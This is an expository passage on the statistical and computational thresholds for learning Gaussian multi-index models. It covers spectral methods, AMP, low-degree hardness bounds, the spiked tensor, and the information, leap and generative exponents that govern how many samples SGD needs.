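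The simplest choice, T(y) = y, gives a matrix with expectation I + 2w\*w\*ᵀ, whose largest eigenvalue is 3. But a single sample contributes a term with an eigenvalue of about y_i/α, and the largest of n labels grows like 2 log n. At d = 10,000 and α = 2, the largest label is typically about 16, which alone gives an eigenvalue of about 8. The eigenvector for that term points along the sample's input, which has an overlap of only 0.04 with w\*. To keep such samples from dominating, α has to grow like log d. Mondelli and Montanari recount that the first guarantee for T(y) = y required n of order d log³ d. Later work lowered this to d log d, and then to a multiple of d by discarding the largest labels.

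For bounded T, the exact condition for an outlier is known, and Kovačević, Zhang and Mondelli (2025), in *Spectral Estimators for Multi-Index Models*, prove it for any number of hidden directions. With one direction, it can be written in terms of

h(y) = T(y)/(c − T(y)),

where c is a constant larger than every value of T. The edge of the bulk fixes c through the equation E[h(y)²] = 1/α, and an outlier appears if

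E[h(y)(z² − 1)] > 1/α.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the stability formula, the left-hand side is at most 1/√(α α_alg). It can exceed 1/α only if α > α_alg, so no choice of T works below the AMP threshold. To reach the threshold, h(y) must equal E[z² − 1 | y]. Solving for T gives, up to a constant factor,

T\*(y) = 1 − 1/E[z² | y].

For noiseless phase retrieval, the weight for a label y is 1 − 1/y. A label of 4 has a weight of 0.75, a label of 0.01 has a weight of −99, and no weight exceeds 1. Earlier methods relied on the large labels, but here the small labels have the weights that are largest in magnitude. A tiny label means that x is almost perpendicular to w\*, so its large negative weight penalizes candidates that overlap with that x.

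Small labels need care because 1/y has an infinite average. Among 10,000 noiseless labels, the smallest is typically around 2 × 10⁻⁸, which would get a weight of about −60 million. With even slight label noise, such a label does not show that the projection is that small. Mondelli and Montanari therefore use

T(y) = (y₊ − 1)/(y₊ + √(2α) − 1), with y₊ = max(y, 0),

which is bounded for every α above 1/2 and tends to 1 − 1/y as α falls to 1/2. At α = 0.6, its most negative weight is about −10.5. For noiseless labels, h(y) is then (y − 1)/√(2α), so it has the optimal shape at every α. The student does not need to know the noise level to use this function.

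Mondelli and Montanari prove that, with this T, the leading eigenvector achieves weak recovery at every α > 1/2. The theorem takes the same limit of vanishing label noise as their lower bound. Since no estimator works below 1/2, the spectral method has the best possible threshold. They also show that a non-negative T cannot match it, because h in the condition above would then be non-negative too, and the lowest achievable threshold would be 1/E[max(z² − 1, 0)²], or about 0.62.

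The method also works on less idealized data. Mondelli and Montanari reconstructed a photograph of Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus* from simulated diffraction patterns, which are far from Gaussian. Their method gave a good estimate at α = 4, while a method that discards large labels needed α = 12 for a similar result. *Optimal Estimation in Orthogonally Invariant Generalized Linear Models* (2026) derives the optimal spectral threshold for a wider class of random inputs and shows that it differs from the Gaussian threshold only through one ratio of cumulants. In practice, the eigenvector is often the starting point for gradient descent. Chen and Shen (2025) analyze this combination in *Learning single index model with gradient descent*.

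### Several hidden directions and the staircase

With several hidden directions, some may need more samples than others. As in a single-index model, AMP learns a direction u at any α > 0 if E[u·z | y] is not always zero, and only above a finite threshold if E[u·z | y] is always zero but E[(u·z)² − 1 | y] is not. If both are always zero, AMP cannot learn u at any fixed α unless it learns another direction first.

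This last possibility produces what Troiani and colleagues call the grand staircase. Once AMP has some overlap with one direction, it can estimate each sample's projection onto that direction and use averages conditional on both the label and this estimate. In the earlier example z₁² + sign(z₁z₂z₃), the expected value of z₂z₃ given only the sign of z₁z₂z₃ is 0, but it becomes 2/π or −2/π once the sign of z₁ is also known. The table lists noiseless examples from Troiani and colleagues.

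| Label | Learned first | Learned later |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ | All three directions, at any α > 0 | – |
| sign(z₁) + sign(z₂) + sign(z₃) | The sum of the three directions, at any α > 0 | The other two dimensions, above about 4.3 |
| z₁z₂ | Both directions, above 0.594 | – |
| z₁z₂z₃ | All three directions, above 3.73 | – |
| z₁² + sign(z₁z₂z₃) | The first direction, above 0.575 | The other two, above 2.47 |
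| sign(z₁z₂z₃) | None, at any fixed α | – |

The product z₁z₂z₃ is learnable but its sign is not, because each factor tends to be large when the product is large in absolute value. For a product of k projections, the threshold grows roughly as k^1.2. A staircase can also have three steps. If the label is z₁² + sign(z₁z₂z₃) + sign(z₃z₄z₅), AMP learns the first direction, then the second and third, then the last two.

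Spectral methods can also find directions sequentially, using those already found to build the next matrix. Montanari and Wang report that Damian, Lee and Bruna proved that such a method generically needs only a number of samples proportional to d. This result gives the right exponent of d but not the constant factor.

### Linearizing AMP

The optimal matrix also follows from AMP. Near zero overlap, the functions that AMP applies at each step are approximately linear. For a single hidden direction, let A be the n × d matrix whose rows are the inputs divided by √d, and let G be the diagonal matrix with entries E[z² | y_i] − 1. AMP then reduces to

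ω^t = A w^t − G ω^{t−1},
w^{t+1} = Aᵀ G ω^t,

where w^t is the estimate of the signal and ω^t holds the corresponding estimates of the n projections. The term −Gω^{t−1} is the Onsager correction.

If the iteration settles at a fixed point, the first line gives ω = (I + G)⁻¹Aw. Putting this into the second line gives

w = Aᵀ G(I + G)⁻¹ A w.

The diagonal entries of G(I + G)⁻¹ are 1 − 1/E[z² | y_i]. The fixed point is therefore an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1, of the matrix that the optimal preprocessing produces. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Multi-View Spiked Wigner Models* (2026) applies the same idea to several related spiked matrices and proves that above the threshold an outlier eigenvalue appears at exactly 1.

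Eliminating w instead of ω gives ω^{t+1} = (AAᵀ − I)G ω^t, which is power iteration with an n × n matrix that is not symmetric. Defilippis, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Spectral Transitions in High-Dimensional Multi-Index Models*, extend both versions to k hidden directions by replacing each weight with a k × k matrix. The weights of the symmetric version become

T(y) = I − E[zzᵀ | y]⁻¹,

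and the full matrix has dk rows, so its leading eigenvector contains k vectors of length d. The same matrix is the Hessian of a quadratic loss whose weights depend on the labels.

For the asymmetric version, they predict that the bulk lies in a disk of radius √(α/α_alg) in the complex plane and that the signal's eigenvalue is at α/α_alg. The eigenvalue therefore leaves the disk when α exceeds α_alg, the AMP threshold. Above this threshold, each iteration multiplies the signal by α/α_alg and the noise by √(α/α_alg), so the overlap grows by a factor of √(α/α_alg). For phase retrieval, this factor is √(2α), the same growth per step that AMP achieves from a random start. In a simulation with y = z₁z₂, n = 10,000 and α = 1, the predicted radius was 1.30, and two eigenvalues appeared outside the disk, close to the predicted 1.68.

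The two versions have the same threshold but different accuracy above it. For phase retrieval at α = 1, their formulas give an overlap of about 0.48 for the symmetric version and 0.41 for the asymmetric one.

Defilippis and colleagues stated these spectral predictions as two conjectures, one for each version, because their argument does not prove them in general. They used state evolution to show that fixed points correlated with the signal exist above the threshold, but this does not rule out a larger eigenvalue unrelated to the signal.

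### Where the spectral method provably matches AMP

In February 2026, Montanari and Wang listed as an open problem whether a matching spectral algorithm exists for more than one direction. In the same paper, they credited 2025 papers by Kovačević and colleagues and by Defilippis and colleagues with achieving weak recovery above α_alg. The two statements are hard to reconcile as written, but the proofs available at the time covered only some models.

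Kovačević and colleagues keep one number T(y) per sample, even with several directions. They prove that the lowest threshold any such T can achieve is the smallest value of

1 / E[(E[(u·z)² − 1 | y])²]

over all unit vectors u. This is the stability formula for a single direction, applied to the most favorable one. It equals the AMP threshold if the matrices E[zzᵀ | y] have the same eigenvectors for every label, as they do for z₁z₂, for sign(z₁z₂) and for the squared length of z. The problem then splits into separate single-index problems. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) uses this structure to give each direction its own spectral threshold when the label is a weighted sum of functions of single projections.

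A poor choice of T can more than double the α that the spectral method needs. Kovačević and colleagues simulated a mixture in which each label was |z₁| with probability 0.6 and |z₂| otherwise, with d = 1500 and a cosine of 0.3 between the hidden directions. The second eigenvector correlated with the signals only above α = 19 when they used the T that is optimal for ordinary phase retrieval, but began to do so below α = 7 when they used the T designed for the mixture.

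When the eigenvectors of E[zzᵀ | y] change with the label, a spectral method with one scalar weight per sample may not reach the AMP threshold. For example, if y = z₁/z₂, the label determines the line through the origin and (z₁, z₂), and this line turns as y changes. For any fixed u, the mean square in the formula above is 1/2, so the best spectral method with scalar weights needs α > 2, while the AMP threshold is 1. Matrix weights can close this gap because they can favor a different direction for each label.

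Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo settled the general case in *Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models* (August 2026). They prove that the symmetric method of Defilippis and colleagues has a single threshold, equal to AMP's, and that no bounded matrix weights of any fixed size give a lower one. For other weights, they cannot rule out that the method works at one α and fails at a larger one. Because the blocks of the large matrix all reuse the same inputs, the main difficulty was showing that no noise eigenvalue lies above the edge of the bulk.

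The theorem assumes that the eigenvalues of E[zzᵀ | y] stay above some positive constant, because otherwise the weights I − E[zzᵀ | y]⁻¹ are unbounded or undefined. The label sign(z₁z₂) satisfies this condition, with eigenvalues 1 ± 2/π. Noiseless phase retrieval does not, since E[z² | y] = y can be arbitrarily close to zero, but Mondelli and Montanari's result covers that case. The label z₁/z₂ also violates the condition, because one eigenvalue is always zero.

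A student can get around this condition by adding noise to the labels. Suppose the student replaces a random fraction ε of the labels with fresh draws from the overall distribution of y. Then E[zzᵀ | y] becomes (1 − ε)E[zzᵀ | y] + εI, whose eigenvalues are at least ε, and the theorem applies. The noise multiplies the threshold by 1/(1 − ε)², an increase of about 2% for ε = 0.01. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, a spectral method of this kind achieves weak recovery at every α above α_alg, for any Gaussian multi-index model in which α_alg is positive and finite.

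Weak recovery here only requires a non-vanishing overlap with at least one hidden direction, so the theorem gives the threshold for the first step of the staircase but not for the later ones. The conjecture about the asymmetric version also remains open when the matrices E[zzᵀ | y] have no common eigenvectors.

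## Judging whether a gap is real

AMP and the spectral methods of the last section stop working at the same α_alg. In phase retrieval, α_alg and α_IT are both 1/2, so no method can achieve weak recovery from fewer samples. In the sparse spiked matrix, exhaustive search succeeds at signal strengths where both methods fail, and an undiscovered efficient algorithm might succeed there too.

Nobody can currently rule out an undiscovered efficient algorithm that would close the gap. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, points out that a proof that none exists would settle whether P equals NP. Assuming P ≠ NP doesn't help with present tools, because that assumption concerns the worst possible input, while an estimator only has to work on typical random data. The evidence for hardness is indirect. Some results prove that a whole class of algorithms fails, and others prove that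 an efficient algorithm for the problem would also solve a second problem that researchers believe to be hard.

### First-order methods

At each step, a first-order method multiplies the data matrix or its transpose by a vector, and it may apply any function to the coordinates of the result. Gradient descent on a single-index model is a first-order method because it computes the projections w·x, applies the derivative of the loss to each, and multiplies the result by the transposed data. Celentano, Montanari and Wu proved in 2020, for regression and low-rank matrix models, that no first-order method has a lower error after t steps than AMP with the best choice of functions. They rewrite any such method as AMP followed by post-processing, which is possible because the Onsager terms depend only on earlier iterates. AMP's iterates behave like the signal plus Gaussian noise, so the posterior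 mean is the best estimate of the signal from them.

The theorem keeps the number of steps t fixed as d grows, so it isn't useful for phase retrieval from a random start, which takes about log d steps. It does apply if every method receives the same initial overlap.

### Low-degree polynomials

Low-degree bounds cover a different class of algorithms, namely all polynomials of degree up to D in the entries of the data. Counting the triangles in a graph takes a polynomial of degree 3. Spectral methods need a degree of about log d. For example, suppose the noise eigenvalues of a matrix M lie between −1 and 1 and the signal produces an outlier at 1.1. The trace of M^{2k} is at most d without the outlier and at least 1.1^{2k} with it. At d = 10,000, the second bound exceeds the first once k reaches 49, and the trace of M^{98} is a polynomial of degree 98.

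The working heuristic is that polynomials of degree about log d are at least as powerful as polynomial-time algorithms, and that degree D corresponds to a running time of about e^D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The bounds themselves are theorems about polynomials.

The simplest bounds concern detection, the task of telling data with a signal from pure noise. The degree-D advantage is the largest average that a polynomial of degree at most D can have on data with a signal, if its mean square on pure noise is 1. If the advantage stays bounded as d grows, no such polynomial has averages in the two cases that differ by much more than its own fluctuations. For data of the form Y = X + Z with standard Gaussian noise Z,

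Adv² = Σ_{k≤D} E[⟨X, X′⟩^k] / k!,

where X and X′ are independent draws of the signal.

### The spiked tensor

A spiked tensor of order 3 has entries

Y_ijk = λ u_i u_j u_k + Z_ijk,

where u has d entries of ±1. Here λ multiplies the signal directly. An exhaustive search computes Σ Y_ijk x_i x_j x_k for each of the 2^d candidates x. The true u scores about λd³, while the largest score that noise alone produces is about 1.2d². The search therefore works once λ is of order 1/d.

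An efficient alternative is to flatten the tensor into a d × d² matrix and multiply it by its transpose. The signal contributes an eigenvalue of λ²d³ to the product. Apart from a multiple of the identity, the noise resembles a symmetric matrix with entries of size d, for which the BBP transition occurs at a signal eigenvalue of d^{3/2}. An outlier eigenvalue therefore appears when λ > d^{−3/4}.

Iterative methods do worse from a random start. Tensor power iteration replaces x by the vector with entries Σ Y_ijk x_j x_k, which turns a small overlap m into about λdm². A random start has m of about 1/√d, so the overlap grows only if λ is above roughly d^{−1/2}, and AMP has the same difficulty.

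| Method | Signal needed, order 3 | Signal needed, order r | Order 3 at d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | d^{−1} | d^{−(r−1)/2} | 0.0001 |
| Flattening and leading eigenvector | d^{−3/4} | d^{−r/4} | 0.001 |
| Power iteration or AMP, random start | d^{−1/2} | d^{−1/2} | 0.01 |

These are orders of magnitude, without constants or logarithms. At r = 2, the spiked matrix, all three coincide.

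To find the low-degree bound for r = 3, note that ⟨X, X′⟩ = λ²(u·u′)³, and that u·u′ is a sum of d random signs, so it is close to √d times a standard Gaussian g. The k-th term of Adv² is then about

λ^{2k} d^{3k/2} E[g^{3k}] / k!,

which is zero for odd k and roughly (3.2 λ² d^{3/2} √k)^k for even k. The sum stays bounded as long as λ is below a small multiple of

d^{−3/4} D^{−1/4}.

With D near log d, this bound matches the flattening method up to logarithms. Larger degrees allow weaker signals, but halving the signal requires a degree 16 times as large. The bound falls to 1/d only when D reaches d, which corresponds to exhaustive search. The spiked tensor therefore has a gradual trade-off between signal and running time. At r = 2 the factor of D disappears, and the threshold is sharp.

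Weak recovery is an estimation task, and detection can be easier. For example, if a graph contains an unusually dense group of vertices, the total number of edges may reveal that the group exists without showing where it is. For estimation, the relevant quantity is the smallest mean squared error that any polynomial of degree D can achieve. Fu and Sohn (2026) prove in *Low-degree estimation thresholds in planted hypergraphs and tensor PCA* that when the signal strength is below a small multiple of d^{−r/4}D^{−(r−2)/4}, no such polynomial does better than a guess that ignores the data. The result holds for a broad class of priors and for degrees up to a small power of d.

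Fu and Sohn also list Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient descent, among the methods that reach d^{−r/4}. Wein cites the same paper for the opposite conclusion, that gradient descent is suboptimal for the spiked tensor, and adds that a variant called averaged gradient descent fixes this. The power iteration estimate above fits Wein's account.

### Sharp thresholds for hidden sets

For some sparse signals, low-degree bounds now match AMP's predictions down to the constant. Suppose that K of the d entries of u are 1 and the rest are 0, with K much larger than √d but much smaller than d. The matrix case is the problem of finding a K × K block with a raised mean λ. Hajek, Wu and Xu (2018), in *Submatrix localization via message passing*, derive the recursion

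x_{t+1} = s exp(x_t), with s = λ²K²/d,

where √x is the distance between the scores of members and non-members, in standard deviations of the noise. Since exp(x) is never less than e·x, the recursion has no fixed point when s > 1/e, and x grows until the two groups separate. When s is below 1/e, x stops before it reaches 1, which is useless for picking out a rare group. The statistical threshold is s = 4(K/d) log(d/K), or 0.028 when one entry in a thousand belongs to the block, compared with 0.368 for message passing. Hajek and colleagues left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm works at or below 1/e.

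For a symmetric tensor of order r, the same calculation gives exp((r − 1)x) in place of exp(x), and the threshold becomes

e λ² K^{2(r−1)} / ((r − 2)! d^{r−1}) = 1.

Corinzia and colleagues had predicted this value from a heuristic analysis of AMP. Fu and Sohn prove that below it, polynomials of degree up to some power of d do no better than an estimate that ignores the data, and that above it, polynomials of degree about log d recover almost the whole set. They also turn these polynomials into a polynomial-time algorithm. The same formula holds for a hypergraph in which each edge joins r vertices, edges inside a hidden set appear with probability q₁, and all other edges appear with probability q₀. The signal λ is then (q₁ − q₀)/√(q₀(1 − q₀)).

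The agreement ends when K falls below √d. In an ordinary graph with a hidden set of d^{0.4} vertices and a background edge probability of d^{−0.5}, q₁ must exceed d^{−0.15} under the formula, but polynomials of constant degree succeed once q₁ exceeds d^{−0.2}. At d = 1,000,000, these thresholds are about 0.13 and 0.06. Fu and Sohn prove that d^{−0.2} is the correct low-degree threshold, which settles a question that was open even for graphs.

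### Statistical queries and reductions

In the statistical-query model, an algorithm asks for the average of some function over the data distribution instead of seeing samples. Each answer can be off by up to about 1/√n, and an adversary may choose the error. A lower bound in this model shows that every such algorithm needs either many queries or very accurate answers, whatever it computes between queries. These bounds seem relevant to gradient descent because a gradient is an average over samples. Wein explains that they rule out the standard way of analyzing gradient descent but do not strictly imply that it fails.

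Because its query errors can be adversarial, the statistical query model overestimates how many samples spectral methods need. In phase retrieval, suppose a learner queries the d² entries of the average of y(xxᵀ − I) one at a time. If errors of size 1/√n all align, they form a matrix with an eigenvalue of d/√n, which is small compared with the signal only if n is well above d². The random errors in real samples mostly cancel, so n proportional to d is enough. For the same reason, query bounds overestimate the difficulty of the spiked tensor problem. They are more reliable for exponents in learning problems, which the next section covers. Under suitable conditions, a low-degree detection bound and a query bound imply each other.

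Reductions cover every polynomial-time algorithm, but they rely on an assumption, usually that the planted clique problem is hard. The problem is to find k vertices that are all connected to each other in an otherwise random graph. With 10,000 vertices, an exhaustive search works from about k = 27, while the known efficient algorithms need k to be of order √10,000 = 100. A reduction is a polynomial-time procedure that converts random instances of planted clique into random instances of another problem, so that an efficient algorithm for the second would also solve the first. The conversion has to produce the right distribution, which is difficult. Researchers have so far failed to reduce even random 4-SAT to random 3-SAT at comparable densities, according to *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (Hsieh, Kane and colleagues, 2026). Reductions also haven't reproduced sharp thresholds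 such as λ = 1 in the spiked matrix, so they are more informative about exponents than about constants.

### Algorithms that exploit exact algebra

Some efficient algorithms succeed where AMP, statistical queries and low-degree polynomials fail. Suppose there are d unknown bits, and each equation gives the parity of the sum of three of them. The task is to distinguish these equations from ones with random right-hand sides. Gaussian elimination does this with slightly more than d equations, while low-degree polynomials need about d^{3/2}. At d = 10,000, that is about ten thousand equations versus a million. But if 1% of the equations are wrong, the chance that 10,000 of them are all correct is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and elimination fails. Researchers believe that d^{3/2} is then the true threshold for efficient algorithms.

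Noiseless phase retrieval has a similar weakness. AMP needs α above 1.13 for perfect recovery, but Song, Zadik and Bruna showed in 2021 that d + 1 samples are enough for an algorithm that uses lattice reduction, a method for finding short integer combinations. Any d + 1 inputs in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation Σ c_i x_i = 0. Taking the projection onto w\* gives

Σ c_i s_i √y_i = 0,

where s_i = ±1 is the missing sign of the i-th projection. The numbers c_i√y_i are known, so the signs are an integer relation among them, and lattice reduction finds it. Since there are 2^{d+1} sign patterns, the labels must be accurate to more than d binary digits just to single out the right one. At d = 100, an error of 10⁻³⁰ is already too large.

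Both algorithms rely on an exact relation that a little noise destroys, so they do not change the thresholds for noisy data. They also do not change the weak-recovery threshold of phase retrieval, because it is a statistical limit. The spiked tensor is a different kind of exception. An ordinary spectral method that tolerates noise outperforms AMP in that model, and low-degree polynomials predict the right scale. This is a reason not to equate α_alg with AMP's threshold in every model.

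### The low-degree conjecture after 2025

In 2018, Hopkins proposed conditions under which low-degree bounds should hold for all efficient algorithms. The entries of the pure-noise data must be independent, the signal must not depend on how the indices are labelled, and the test must still work when noise replaces a small constant fraction of the entries. Hopkins conjectured that, under these conditions, no polynomial-time test succeeds reliably if the advantage stays bounded up to a degree slightly above log d.

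Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) refuted a version of this conjecture for longer running times in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. Mao (2026) then refuted the polynomial-time version in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, using a random graph in which any small set of edges looks like independent coin flips. Each vertex has a hidden point, and low-degree polynomials of that point, modulo 2, determine its edges to a few fixed "anchor" vertices. To distinguish this graph from a purely random one, a test takes about log d anchors and √d other vertices. For each other vertex, it multiplies small groups of edges to the anchors and writes the products in a column. The columns are linearly independent in a purely random graph but not in Mao's.

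The test still works under noise because each column depends on only about log d edges. If the noise rate is small enough, noise leaves a growing number of columns unchanged, and these are still linearly dependent. Tolerance to noise is therefore not enough to rule out algebraic tricks. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that remains detectable after noise, but leaves open how to define such structure.

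Exceptions also exist when the entries of the pure-noise data are not independent. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives an example with a rotationally symmetric noise distribution. A more natural exception is inferring the label at the root of a tree from noisy copies at its leaves. Wein notes that belief propagation is efficient and optimal for this problem, but low-degree polynomials can fail.

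Other recent work shows that a low-degree bound can rule out more than low-degree tests. Hsieh and colleagues show that for strings of bits whose distribution is unchanged by reordering, a vanishing low-degree advantage rules out every test once there is some noise. For Gaussian matrices, their result covers only statistics that count small subgraphs. Chen and Li (2026), in *Low-degree hardness rules out eigenvalue tests but not eigenvector tests*, extend this to all tests that use only the eigenvalues of a noisy symmetric matrix. They also construct matrices that an efficient test can recognize from the eigenvectors, despite a vanishing advantage. If the signal has no preferred directions, as in a spiked matrix with a Gaussian prior, the eigenvectors contain no extra information. A vanishing advantage then means that no test, efficient or not, works after a little noise is added, so there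 is no gap.

Researchers still use the low-degree method, but more cautiously. *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs* (2026) treats low-degree hardness as convincing evidence of computational hardness in natural problems, while *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) uses the conjecture only as a working hypothesis for the models it studies. Continuing to use the method seems reasonable, since Wein lists dozens of models in which low-degree predictions are consistent with the best known algorithms, and the refutations of Hopkins's conjecture use distributions built specifically to refute it.

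### A checklist for a claimed gap

- Is α_IT a theorem or a replica prediction? If it is only a prediction, the gap may be wrong at the statistical end as well.
- Does the evidence concern the exponent or the constant? A reduction or a query bound usually says little about a gap between α = 1 and α = 1.36. The optimality of AMP among first-order methods and sharp low-degree bounds say more.
- Does the evidence concern the same task? A bound for detection does not automatically give the threshold for estimation, and a gap for perfect recovery may coexist with no gap for weak recovery.
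- How large a degree does the low-degree bound cover, and do polynomials succeed above the threshold? A bound up to a power of d is much stronger than one that stops near log d. Without a matching success, polynomials might simply be bad at the problem.
- Does the gap remain when the labels are slightly noisy? The interval from 1 to 1.13 in phase retrieval is hard for AMP, but lattice reduction solves the exactly noiseless problem there.
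- Could the data satisfy hidden algebraic relations? Parities, codes and integer-valued unknowns call for more suspicion than a smooth link function with Gaussian inputs and noisy labels.
- Has anyone tried methods other than AMP and gradient descent? For the spiked tensor of order 3 at d = 10,000, flattening the tensor lowers the required signal by a factor of about ten.

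## How the samples needed by stochastic gradient descent grow with dimension

In phase retrieval, AMP and the spectral method succeed with a number of samples proportional to d, and no method succeeds with a lower power of d. One-pass SGD on the square loss can need a higher power, depending on how the link function expands in Hermite polynomials.

### The information exponent

The first Hermite polynomials after the constant are

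He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z, He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

For a standard Gaussian z, the product of two different Hermite polynomials He_j(z) and He_k(z) averages to zero, and He_j(z)² averages to j!. Any link function g of finite variance is a weighted sum of these polynomials, g = Σ c_j He_j. If two standard Gaussians z and z′ have correlation m, then He_j(z)He_j(z′) averages to j! m^j. The projections of an input onto w\* and onto a candidate w are such a pair, where m is the cosine of the angle between w\* and w.

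Suppose the student knows g and fits g(w·x) to noiseless labels. The population loss is then

2 Σ_j j! c_j² (1 − m^j).

For phase retrieval, z² = 1 + He₂(z), so the formula gives 4(1 − m²), as in the first section. For He₃, it gives 12(1 − m³).

The information exponent k is the degree of the first non-zero term in the expansion of g after the constant. (Earlier sections used k for the number of hidden directions.) Near m = 0 the loss falls in proportion to m^k, so its slope is proportional to m^{k−1}. The sigmoid and the ReLU, which is max(z, 0), have k = 1, while z² and |z| have k = 2. Ben Arous and colleagues point out that a small change to g can matter a great deal. For example, z³ = He₃ + 3He₁ has k = 1, but subtracting 3z leaves He₃, which has k = 3.

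If the student's activation differs from g and has coefficients b_j, the loss depends on m through −2 Σ j! b_j c_j m^j, so a degree contributes only if both functions contain it. For m to grow from a small positive value, the first non-zero product b_j c_j must also be positive. For two even functions with second coefficients of opposite sign, m = 0 is a local minimum, and SGD does not escape it in polynomial time. A network can avoid this by giving its neurons output weights of both signs.

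### Why one-pass descent spends its samples near zero overlap

When m is small, a step of size γ on a fresh sample changes m by roughly

γ (c m^{k−1} + ξ),

where c is a constant and ξ is a random error of typical size 1. The first term is the slope of the population loss, and the second is there because a single sample gives only a noisy estimate of that slope.

A random start has m of about 1/√d. Over T steps near the start, the slope terms add up to about T d^{−(k−1)/2}, while the errors, which are independent, add up to about √T. The slope terms exceed the errors only once T reaches about

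d^{k−1}.

The step size must be small enough, of order d^{−k/2}, to keep the accumulated errors from erasing the initial overlap. With that step size, d^{k−1} samples are just enough to double the overlap.

If k is at least 3, each doubling of m takes 2^{k−2} times fewer samples than the one before, so the first doubling takes most of the samples. If k = 2, every doubling takes about d samples, and m must double about ½ log₂ d times to get from 1/√d to a constant, so the total is of order d log d. If k = 1, the slope does not depend on m, but noise in the other d − 1 directions limits the step size to order 1/d, so the student needs about d samples.

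Ben Arous and colleagues proved these rates up to logarithmic factors. Their guarantees require n to be somewhat larger than d log² d for k = 2 and d^{k−1} log² d for k ≥ 3. Their lower bounds are d log d for k = 2 and d^{k−1} for k ≥ 3, but the bound for k ≥ 3 assumes suitably small steps. For larger steps, they rule out only n below d^{k/2}.

For the label He₃(w\*·x) at d = 1,000, the initial overlap is about 0.03, so the slope term is about a thousandth of the error in each step. Ignoring constants, the student needs about d² = 1,000,000 samples, compared with d log d ≈ 6,900 for phase retrieval. If we ignore the noise, about two thirds of the run goes into raising the overlap from 0.03 to 0.1, and only 6% into raising it from 0.5 to 0.9.

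Ben Arous and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations at d = 3,000. With this label and a random start, they gave SGD 30,000 samples per dimension, and it used almost all of them to reach a visible overlap. For both this label and phase retrieval, 500 samples per dimension were enough when SGD started from an overlap of 0.5.

### Several directions and the leap exponent

With several hidden directions, one-pass SGD can use the directions it has already found to find others. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, use the leap exponent to measure how much this helps. They write the label as a sum of products of Hermite polynomials in z₁, z₂ and so on, and add the terms one at a time. For each term, they count the total degree of the variables that no earlier term contained. The leap L is the largest of these counts when the terms are ordered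 to make that largest count as small as possible.

| Label | Leap | Samples for one-pass SGD, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ | 1 | d |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ | 2 | d |
| z₁z₂z₃ | 3 | d² |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | d³ |

The first label is a staircase function. SGD learns z₁ from the linear term, after which z₁z₂ acts like a linear term in z₂, and so on. In general, SGD needs about d^{L−1} samples, or d if L = 1. A kernel method, which fixes its features before training, needs about d^q samples for a polynomial of degree q, whether or not the polynomial has this staircase structure.

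During training, the loss stays flat while SGD searches for the next group of directions and drops when it finds them. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 neurons on 100 inputs of ±1, with the label

z₁ + z₁⋯z₅ + z₁⋯z₉ + z₁⋯z₁₄.

The network learned the four terms in order, in roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. The last three plateaus correspond to leaps of 4, 4 and 5.

For general networks, this scaling is a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved it for a class of functions on Gaussian inputs, with a two-layer network trained one layer at a time. With Gaussian inputs, the leap also has to be independent of the choice of axes. For example, the label z₁ + z₂ + (z₁ − z₂)² has a leap of 2, although it seems to have a leap of 1 because z₁ and z₂ both appear linearly. The linear part reveals only the direction of their sum, and their difference appears only as a square.

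### The generative exponent

The exponents k and L are not fundamental limits. AMP learns z₁z₂z₃ once α exceeds 3.73, while one-pass SGD needs order d² samples. SGD is at a disadvantage because the gradient of the square loss,

2(ŷ − y) σ′(w·x) x, with ŷ = σ(w·x),

contains the label only as a factor y. Averaged over the data, it depends on the labels only through their correlation with functions of x. Methods limited to noisy versions of such correlations need about d^{k/2} samples, according to statistical-query lower bounds. SGD on a smoothed version of the loss achieves this rate, but AMP and the spectral methods do better by applying a nonlinear function to the labels first.

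For example, when y = He₃(z), the average of yx gives no information about w\*, because yz averages to zero. But sign(y)z averages to −0.44, so the average of sign(y)x points along −w\*. At d = 1,000, averaging sign(y)x over only 1,000 samples gives an overlap of about 0.40.

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent k\* as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. Equivalently, k\* is the smallest positive degree j for which E[He_j(z) | y] is nonzero for some labels. By the stability formula, α_alg is 0 if k\* = 1, positive and finite if k\* = 2, and infinite if k\* > 2.

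A non-constant polynomial has k\* = 2 if it is even and k\* = 1 otherwise, but its information exponent can be as high as its degree.

Damian and colleagues prove that statistical-query algorithms and low-degree polynomials need about d^{k\*/2} samples when k\* is at least 2. They also give an efficient algorithm that achieves this rate. It transforms the labels, builds a matrix or vector from the Hermite polynomials of degree k\*, and starts a power iteration from the resulting direction.

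### Two gradient steps on the same sample

This algorithm has to know which transformation to apply. Gradient descent can produce one by itself if it uses a sample twice. Take a neuron σ(w·x) with a random start w⁰ and consider only the part of the gradient that contains the label. A first step of size η on the sample (x, y) gives

w¹ = w⁰ + η y σ′(w⁰·x) x.

Since ‖x‖² is about d, the neuron's projection of the same input changes to

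w¹·x ≈ u + ηd y σ′(u), with u = w⁰·x.

The projection now depends on the label. A second step on the sample moves the weights along y σ′(w¹·x) x, and a Taylor expansion gives

y σ′(w¹·x) ≈ y σ′(u) + ηd y² σ′(u)σ″(u) + ½(ηd)² y³ σ′(u)²σ‴(u) + …

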